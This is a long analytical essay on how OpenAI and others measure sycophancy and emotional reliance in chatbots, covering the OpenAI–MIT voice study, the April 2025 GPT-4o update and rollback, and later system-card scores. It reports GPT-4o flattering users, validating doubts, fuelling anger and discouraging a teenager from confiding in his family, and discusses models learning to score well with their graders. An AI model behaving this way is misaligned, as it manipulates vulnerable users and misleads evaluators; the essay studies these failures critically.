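For the parallel study, OpenAI built 25 automated graders, which it calls EmoClassifiersV1. Each labels a conversation yes, no or unsure on one question. OpenAI drew the questions partly from research literature and partly from data such as the red-teaming of GPT-4o, so some of the experts' observations from 2024 eventually became part of a measurement.

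Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and potential dependence. If one finds any, the system runs the narrower classifiers linked to it. Of the twenty narrower classifiers, twelve examine what the user says, for example whether the user prefers the chatbot to people ("It's easier to talk to you than to my friends"). Six check the model's messages for behavior such as using pet names, making demands or claiming to be sentient, and two examine exchanges between the user and the model. Under the instructions, telling the user "I want you to keep talking to me" counts as the model expressing a desire, but "I hope you have a great day!" doesn't.

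Press accounts of the study give both 3 million conversations and nearly 40 million interactions. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI ran roughly 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The larger press figure is most likely the 36 million rounded up, which would make it a count of classifier answers. That is about twelve answers per conversation, which fits a set of 25 classifiers whose narrower questions are often skipped. Most of those answers were presumably "no", so the figure does not count 40 million emotional exchanges.

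No person at OpenAI read the conversations, which protected users' privacy but prevented a closer look at individual cases. The classifiers analyzed transcripts, so, like the text-based tests in 2024, they could not detect tone of voice. OpenAI checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples and expected some mistakes.

In the analysis of the trial, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation, which made false alarms a particular risk in long conversations. As a check, the researchers calculated the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation of N messages, m of them flagged, that chance is 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K), where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. A conversation of 20 messages with one flag would score 1 under the one-flag rule, but 0.25 with samples of five.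 This adjustment lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat, but they still had the most emotional cues.

### Heavy voice users

OpenAI compared two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. Users joined the "power users" group the first day they were among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages, and they stayed in it for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice users.

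In mid-November 2024, a pop-up invited both groups to take an eleven-question survey, and 4,076 people answered, 1,743 of them power users. The differences were small. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed. Most people in both groups did not see ChatGPT as a friend. The pop-up appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone would not have seen the survey.

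The classifiers showed a larger gap. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and triggered some more than twice as often, including the one for pet names. But power users varied widely. OpenAI looked more closely at about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them rarely or never, for example in under 1% of conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. A tester who samples users at random or reports an average will largely miss these frequent cases.

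For around 400 people, OpenAI had both survey answers and enough English conversations to analyse. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also showed more emotional cues, such as seeking support and expressing affection. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves, though people who answer a voluntary survey may be unusually aware of it.

OpenAI also followed power users for about three months and fitted a line to each person's daily share of flagged conversations. Most lines were flat or fell slightly, and a small group rose. The flat lines offer little reassurance, because OpenAI enrolled people on one of their busiest days, when any intense phase might already have peaked. It therefore could not see how they had become heavy users.

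The trial assigned people to voice or text at random, and the researchers found no clear evidence that speaking to ChatGPT makes people more emotional. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, however, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. The researchers conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. ChatGPT's older voice mode, the chain of three models, even set off the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode, which one would not expect if more natural speech caused the higher rates in voice. The researchers say another possible reason is that users hadn't yet got used to the new mode.

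### What the trial could have missed

Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits, or 39%, finished the trial. To count as finishing, participants had to complete the main surveys, hold at least ten conversations in their assigned form, and never miss the daily survey for more than three days in a row. People who found the neutral voice tedious may have given up more readily than people who enjoyed the engaging one. If so, the remaining groups were no longer quite random. Someone in a crisis is also unlikely to keep filling in daily surveys.

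Paying participants and assigning them tasks also made their use artificial. Emotional use is mostly voluntary, and the researchers expect that assigning topics and voices reduced it. The 981 participants held 31,857 conversations, about 32 each, or slightly more than one a day. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. The trial's data therefore mostly describe people new to voice mode doing a short daily task, and are much weaker evidence about people who choose to talk every night to a voice they like.

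The researchers acknowledge that four weeks may be too short for friendships to weaken or for a habit to become hard to break, and that a comparison group with no chatbot would have been useful. They also didn't set out to study vulnerable users.

OpenAI's role calls for some caution because its staff built the classifiers and ran the whole analysis of ordinary use, which outsiders can't repeat without access to the conversations. The trial is easier to trust because an MIT team led the paper and the questions were registered in advance, which limits how far anyone could pick convenient results afterwards. OpenAI published the classifier prompts, so other researchers can use them on their own data. It also put its name to the finding that its heaviest users do worse, which it had no commercial reason to publicize.

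### Running such a trial before a launch

These studies appeared after Advanced Voice Mode was released, too late to affect the decision to release it, but they could have done so on a different schedule. In June 2024 OpenAI postponed the voice alpha by a month, about as long as the trial lasted, though recruitment and analysis would have added several weeks. The engineers would also have had to keep the model unchanged for that whole period, because a developer learns little about the model it releases from a trial of an earlier version.

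The design would also need other comparisons. One group should keep the old model, because a developer about to launch mainly wants to know whether the new model is worse for people than the current one. A second group could wait a month for its account, which would show what happens to people without the chatbot. To learn whether heavy use does harm, the researchers could also randomise time, for instance by limiting some participants to ten minutes a day and letting others talk for as long as they like. Such a limit exposes nobody to extra risk. Because the trouble seems to be concentrated in a small group, the developer should deliberately recruit people who already use voice heavily. The trial would then need a way to notice participants who are getting worse and a rule for when to stop.

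Such a trial would have to be larger. Each group would need about 1,570 finishers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between an old and a new model, before any gain from adjusting for starting scores. At the 2025 completion rate, the developer would have to recruit roughly 8,100 people, and paying each finisher $100 would cost about $314,000. The developer would also have to give several thousand strangers access to an unreleased model, much as developers already do in alpha tests.

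The developer would need to decide beforehand what result would delay the launch, as OpenAI had done for persuasion in 2024. Neither paper proposes a threshold for loneliness or dependence. Choosing one now would be hard because nobody has established how many points on these scales amount to real damage in someone's life. To catch slower effects, the developer could keep the same participants in their assigned groups after launch and question them again after six months, while it can still change the model.

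## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a personality change that passed its tests

OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance with MIT, but it had not made this research part of its routine checks on new versions of ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. It explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

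### Release and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users complained right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged more worrying behaviour too, saying that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

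Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, was also rather sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place until at least the summer.

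### A reward for pleasing the user

OpenAI first trains an update on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

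Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.54. If it makes up 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62.

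The thumbs-up data probably doesn't fully explain the change. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's training, but some developers publish their models at several stages of training, and researchers have measured sycophancy at each one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning generally added more social sycophancy, such as validating the user, than any other stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models. Versions with only the initial training on text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did abandon answers. If GPT-4o is similar, a developer could drop the thumbs-up signal and still have a sycophantic model.

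### The checks before launch

OpenAI described four kinds of check for an update like this one.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff ("vibe checks") | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
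| A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged it. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so it probably did not red-team this personality update to a year-old model.

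OpenAI and some of its employees give different accounts of the warnings. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts overlap, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI knew about the fault before launch.

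The investigation also places the hands-on check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI's list puts it before. In the employees' account, the testers were objecting to the clear winner of that test, a version staff called HH. Users had preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions were too subjective to outweigh good scores and satisfied users, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer, considered it the biggest mistake of the episode. But the choice was harder at the time than it looks now, because a few experts who know the old personality well may dislike almost any change to it. OpenAI gives no figures for how often its testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out fine.

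### Why a short preference test misleads

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 people the current version of its chatbot and another 1,000 a version that flatters. All of them ask about a plan to quit their job and open a café. The current version points out that rent would take most of the café's income, and 600 people give it a thumbs-up. The flattering version calls the plan brave, and 800 people give it a thumbs-up. More of its users also return the next day, so the developer releases that version.

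A month later, researchers ask all 2,000 people whether the advice helped. In the first group 550 say yes, but in the second only 400 do, and several of the others in that group have already signed a lease. In the first test, the users were right about their own preferences, but they pressed the button before they could know how the advice would turn out.

A longer test would fix this only if the developer also changed the measure. If the developer measures return visits, a user who drops her friends and talks to the chatbot every evening counts as a success. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but return visits also rise when people become dependent. By that measure, the heaviest users in the MIT trial, who fared worst on average, would count as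 the greatest successes. Preference tests for voice, such as those for GPT-Live in 2026, have a similar problem because a listener may simply prefer the warmer voice.

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It didn't explain how it would measure that.

### What OpenAI changed

The second post promised several changes to the launch process:

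- Problems with behaviour, including personality, hallucination and deception, can block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer for an alpha.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Launch checks include tests for sycophancy.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

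The sycophancy test has the clearest record of use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports offline evaluation scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model, where lower is better. The card doesn't define the scale, so 0.145 doesn't necessarily mean that 14.5% of replies were sycophantic. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

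Grading the replies was an improvement on the April A/B test, which had recorded only whether people liked the model and how they used it. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the rewards and the test results, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader. The card had no benchmark for emotional dependency, which OpenAI called hard to measure, but the company added a test for emotional reliance that October.

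Later system cards are less informative about sycophancy. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, nor its *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the August update to ChatGPT, has a section on it. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but readers can't tell from the cards. Both cards report that OpenAI checked its live experiments for bad responses on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, which it had not done in April 2025.

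The August card also reports that in long conversations about self-harm with simulated users, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI launched the new model anyway because live experiments showed no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This was a better reason than it had in April 2025, because the live experiments now counted failures. But the card gives no figures for those experiments, so readers can't judge whether they were large enough to catch rare failures.

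OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a case in which it stopped a launch because of sycophancy or an overly warm personality. The safety chapters of the two 2026 cards don't mention an alpha test with volunteers or the impressions of hands-on testers, so there is little public evidence that these promises have changed a decision.

Commercial pressure to bring users back also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

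### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

ChatGPT's most vocal users had complained about flattery. A different group objected on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most people, after 451 days as the default. Within hours, users were posting petitions and farewells under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying subscribers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the persona Rui and believed he existed only in GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another compared using GPT-5 to meeting a new person. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes similar comments in Japanese, one from a user who had cried all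 morning.

The protest was also about control. Of the 31 posts that Lai classed as using the strongest language of coercion, such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts that made little or no mention of lost choice. Expressions of grief and attachment did not increase with coercive language in the same way. People can resent losing a tool they pay for without being attached to it, so counting every #keep4o post as a sign of attachment would overstate the number of attached users.

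OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that is probably hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also leaves out anyone who would have chosen GPT-4o but didn't pay for a subscription. Fortune reported that some users tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

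For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights. A post could count under two reasons. Wu worked alone and used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, so these shares are approximate.

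Both samples consist of people who chose to protest in public, sometimes repeatedly. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. The samples show that some users were attached to this persona, sometimes intensely, but not how common that attachment was among all users.

No launch test had measured this attachment. In a November 2024 survey, OpenAI asked voice users whether a change in personality would upset them, but the model had already been out for months. A developer could ask the same question whenever an A/B test ends and some participants lose the version they have been using. Ideally, they would have used it for several months.

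### Harm and help

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One was from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April after talking to ChatGPT about suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged Adam from confiding in his family. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

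These cases don't establish how much harm the April update caused. It was live for only a few days, and Raine's conversations about suicide had begun in March. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. The chatbot's replies are still evidence of a fault in the product, because a model fails when it encourages a delusion or discourages someone from seeking help, whether or not the person would have recovered.

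Other users credit GPT-4o with helping them through similar trouble. One in Lai's sample wrote that it "saved me from anxiety and depression", and another wrote that it calmed them down in low moments. These accounts are evidence against treating every attached user as a victim, but they have the same weakness as the reports of harm, because nobody knows how these people would have fared with a less flattering model or with none.

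Users often described the later models as cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes that they had lost empathy. GPT-5 also seems to have been safer in a crisis. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found a marked improvement in simulated mental health crises. GPT-5 still responded poorly when the user described feeling addicted to chatbots.

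## OpenAI's emotional reliance test, from October 2025

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance, which the launch tests had lacked. On October 27 it published a post about its work on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, and gave the test scores in a three-page supplement, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It also promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for later models.

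### Deciding what a bad reply is

OpenAI draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and others analysed replies or gave general advice. OpenAI doesn't report how many did each job, or how many worked on attachment rather than on psychosis or suicide.

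OpenAI put the results into written guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each guide describes the features of one kind of sensitive conversation and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want. In the guide on emotional reliance, the threshold is exclusive, harmful attachment. A man who talks to ChatGPT most evenings after football practice would probably fall below that threshold, but he might be above it if he gave up football to talk to ChatGPT.

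The threshold describes a person, but OpenAI also needed a rule for the model's replies. The post gives an example of a reply OpenAI wants, to a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them and says, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It mentions that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

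The post doesn't give a matching example of an unwanted reply, but an obvious one would be "People let you down, and I never will." OpenAI has since been more specific about teenagers. In its August 2026 card, it reports training the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

Many replies are harder to judge. Even the one OpenAI recommends includes an offer to be there "anytime you want to think out loud" and ends with a question that keeps the conversation going. One psychologist might consider this a kind way to open the subject, while another might object that the chatbot is advertising its constant availability to someone who already prefers it to people.

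Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies on the three subjects and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the replies they approved. Two reviewers approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair" and doesn't give the approval rates.

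### How the score works

The score is called "not_unsafe". In its original form, OpenAI calculated it in four steps:

1. It took a conversation from a set of more than 1,000 difficult ones that showed signs of emotional reliance.
2. The model under test wrote the next reply.
3. An automated grader checked this reply against OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT.
4. The score was the share of replies that the grader passed, so a perfect model would score 1.

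The addendum doesn't print the policies, name the grader or report how often the grader agreed with clinicians. A reply passes if it contains nothing the policies prohibit, even if it isn't helpful, so a curt "I'm a computer program" might well pass. The post seems to give the same results but describes them as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behavior", which sounds like a higher standard.

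OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 Instant, the fast model that most ChatGPT users get by default.

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health: delusions, psychosis, mania (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |

Scores on the two new tests improved far more than scores on the older ones. A large gain was likely because OpenAI had designed the October update to fix these problems and used the guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. Part of the gain may reflect training towards the grader, as with GPT-5's sycophancy score.

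The choice of conversations may also have exaggerated the gain, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an older and a newer model each mishandle 1,000 of the same 10,000 conversations, but their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from the older model's 1,000 failures, the older model will score 0. The newer model will fail only about 100 of them and score about 0.9, even though it is no better overall. Real models tend to struggle with the same conversations, so the effect on OpenAI's test was presumably much smaller.

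On OpenAI's test set, the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated that bad replies on emotional reliance fell by about 80%. Clinicians comparing the October version with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired answers in a sample of 507, which means the new model still gave more than half as many as GPT-4o. The clinicians' figure is by far the smallest reduction of the three, and the only one based directly on human judgment. It has a different baseline, so it doesn't contradict the others.

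### GPT-5.1 and the two kinds of measurement

OpenAI first used the test on a new model in November 2025, for GPT-5.1. The release included an Instant model, which OpenAI had made more conversational, and a Thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports offline scores and early online measurements from A/B tests.

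The offline conversations were typically very long, and OpenAI had included bad replies from older models in them. For example, the new model might take over after an older one had told a user for twenty turns that nobody else understood him. This makes the test demanding, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. However, the test can't show whether the new model would have started behaving that way by itself.

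Online measurements avoid that problem because real users talk to the new model from the start, but bad replies are rare and A/B tests are small. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.03% of messages suggest heightened attachment, which would be about 300 in a test with a million messages. If the model answered 5% of those badly, there would be 15 failures. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about four, so a second model with 20 failures might be no worse.

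| New model | Compared with | Offline score | Online result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Instant, October | 0.945, down from 0.986 | Worse, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Instant, August | 0.945, up from 0.688 | Better |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.785, down from 0.812 | Better, with high confidence |

OpenAI called both offline declines slight. The Instant model's score did fall only slightly, but its failure rate rose roughly fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The online result also suggested a decline. The model may have encouraged more attachment because it was more conversational, although the card doesn't test that explanation. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating.

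The Thinking model did slightly worse offline but clearly better online. Both results could be correct, since a model can improve in ordinary conversations and still be poor at recovering from twenty bad turns. The online result is the better guide to how often users receive a bad reply.

The November card also reports new scores for the two older versions of GPT-5 Instant. The August version's score rose from 0.507 in the October card to 0.688, and the October version's rose from 0.976 to 0.986. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, but it doesn't explain these changes.

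### The score in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI replaced the fixed conversations with simulated users. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the older tests were no longer hard enough to separate good models from better ones. In the new test, the simulated user responds to whatever the model says, so flattering or clingy replies can make the rest of the conversation worse. The grader checks every reply instead of only the last one, and the score is the share of replies that pass.

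| Card | New model | Score | Comparison in the same card |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.992 | GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.952 |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.953 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 | 0.981 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.985 |
| May 4 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.963 | GPT-5.3 Instant, 0.995 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | GPT-5.5, 0.915 |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.961 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version, 0.989 |

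These scores can't be compared with those from 2025, and even scores from different months of 2026 don't form a reliable series. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.981 in April, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same model 0.915 in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a new family of three, scored 0.953, which is worse than GPT-5.5's April score but better than its July one.

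OpenAI says in general terms that it updates older models after launch and that its policies, graders and test sets change. It doesn't say which of these lowered GPT-5.5's score. The July table gives GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same scores as in April. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.5 in the meantime, or it may have run only the newer models on a revised test. If it revised the test, even the scores within the July table wouldn't be fully comparable.

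GPT-5.2 Instant's score also changed, from 0.952 in March to 0.992 in May. In the May card, the failure rate rises from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reports that this difference wasn't statistically significant and that bad replies hadn't increased in live experiments. A difference that large would normally be significant with a few hundred independent cases per model, so the test probably contains fewer independent conversations than that, and small changes in the score mean little.

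The per-message score also doesn't show whether failures are spread across conversations or concentrated in a few. A score of 0.95 over twenty conversations of twenty replies each could mean one bad reply in every conversation, or a single conversation in which every reply encouraged someone to drop her friends. The second pattern is more worrying for that user. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.9% of messages. If those failures fell at random, about 55% of twenty-reply conversations would contain at least one. They probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected, but more seriously.

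OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also includes an estimate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI took recent conversations that broadly represented real use, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the result automatically. About 10 replies in 100,000 broke the rules on emotional reliance, compared with 16 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With simulated users, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on 1.5% of messages, or 1,500 in 100,000, so treating the simulated result as the rate in daily use would overstate the problem by a factor of about 150.

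In August OpenAI added a separate test for users under 18, with stricter rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.937 for the model it replaced, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. All of these tests use text, and GPT-Live has its own tests for speech. The August card still had no score for sycophancy.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. The claim combines many kinds of request, so it doesn't establish that Astra handles emotional reliance better. Published scores can also change after launch. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) corrected some of Astra's health results because of a misconfigured test, and added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety reports,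 lists further updates for both of these models from October.

### Looking for 0.15% of users

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that April, this would be about 750,000 people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the estimates are separate and the two groups only partly overlap. Heightened attachment is also not necessarily emotional reliance.

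A developer that tests a model on a small panel will probably miss such users. If each person has a 0.15% chance of belonging to the group, the chance that a random panel of n people includes at least one is 1 − 0.9985ⁿ. For 100 people, that is about 14%. To reach 95%, the developer needs about 2,000 people.

One attached user isn't enough to compare two models, either. A random sample would need about 33,000 people to include 50 attached users. If the 981 people who finished the OpenAI and MIT trial had been a random sample of weekly users, they would have included one or two attached users on average, with a 23% chance of none. The participants weren't a random sample, but the calculation helps explain why even a fairly large trial could provide little evidence about the most attached users.

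An automated search of everyone's conversations solves the problem of numbers but produces false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attached users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Out of 100,000 users, 150 are attached.

- The detector flags 135 of the 150 attached users and misses 15.
- It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,850.
- Of roughly 1,135 people flagged, 135 are attached, so about 12% of the alarms are right.

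A developer that counted the alarms would conclude that 1.1% of users were attached, more than seven times the true share. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would have to correctly classify about 99.985% of unattached users. OpenAI published the 0.15% estimate without its detector's sensitivity or specificity. It explains that a useful detector for such rare events has to tolerate some false positives, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

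The same difficulty affects the estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking in ordinary traffic. If the grader wrongly failed one harmless reply in 10,000, it would report about 10 failures in 100,000 replies, as many as OpenAI found, even if every reply were harmless. The comparison with GPT-5.2 Thinking can still be useful if the grader makes similar mistakes with both models. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check for large increases.

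### Judging replies without following the user

In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the April 2026 card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that these scores measure only whether the model violated a policy. He cares more about whether the response helps or harms the user. Even a grader that judged how useful a reply is wouldn't measure what the user did next. If a model told a lonely woman that she deserves company and suggested that she ring a friend, the reply would pass whether she rang the friend or kept talking to the model until two in the morning.

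In its policy, OpenAI also assumes that encouraging people to seek human company reduces unhealthy attachment. That is plausible, and clinicians helped develop the guidance, but the October post reports no study in which users who received such replies saw more of their friends or depended less on ChatGPT. Gentle redirection could even strengthen the attachment by making the chatbot seem wiser and more caring.

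OpenAI's case for the test is mostly practical. The relevant conversations are so rare that live measurements can't be precise, particularly in a small A/B test. A developer also needs some evidence before it releases a model to everyone. A set of difficult conversations gives it many relevant cases and shows where the model still fails. The developer can also quickly run the same set on two versions of a model.

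This case is fairly strong if the test is used to check the product, because a model that urges someone to abandon his friends is faulty even if he ignores it. The test also gave OpenAI a warning about GPT-5.1 Instant, whereas in April 2025 the company had only its testers' impressions that something was off. But OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant anyway, and neither of the 2025 cards sets a minimum score for release.

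In October 2025, OpenAI had a good opportunity to find out whether the score predicts anything about users, because it was moving them from a version of GPT-5 that failed about half of the test conversations to one that failed about one in forty. It could have introduced the new version to some users, chosen at random, a few weeks before the others, and given both groups the dependence questionnaire from the MIT trial. With even the imperfect detector in the example above, OpenAI could have reached 50 attached users by surveying about 420 of the people it flagged, instead of 33,000 chosen at random.

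## Anthropic and Google: what two other developers test and publish

OpenAI's emotional reliance test counts bad replies from the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has also graded the user's side of conversations, looking for signs that users had grown attached to Claude or could no longer manage without it. A lawsuit filed against Google in March 2026 alleges that its Gemini chatbot drew a man into a fatal delusion, and that the conversations changed once he began using its voice mode.

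### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. Their main subject was disempowerment, by which they mean that a chatbot leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They treated attachment and dependence as two of four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. The other two were treating the model as an authority and being in a vulnerable state.

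Nobody at Anthropic read the sampled conversations. The researchers used Clio, a tool in which language models do the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on every risk and every factor.
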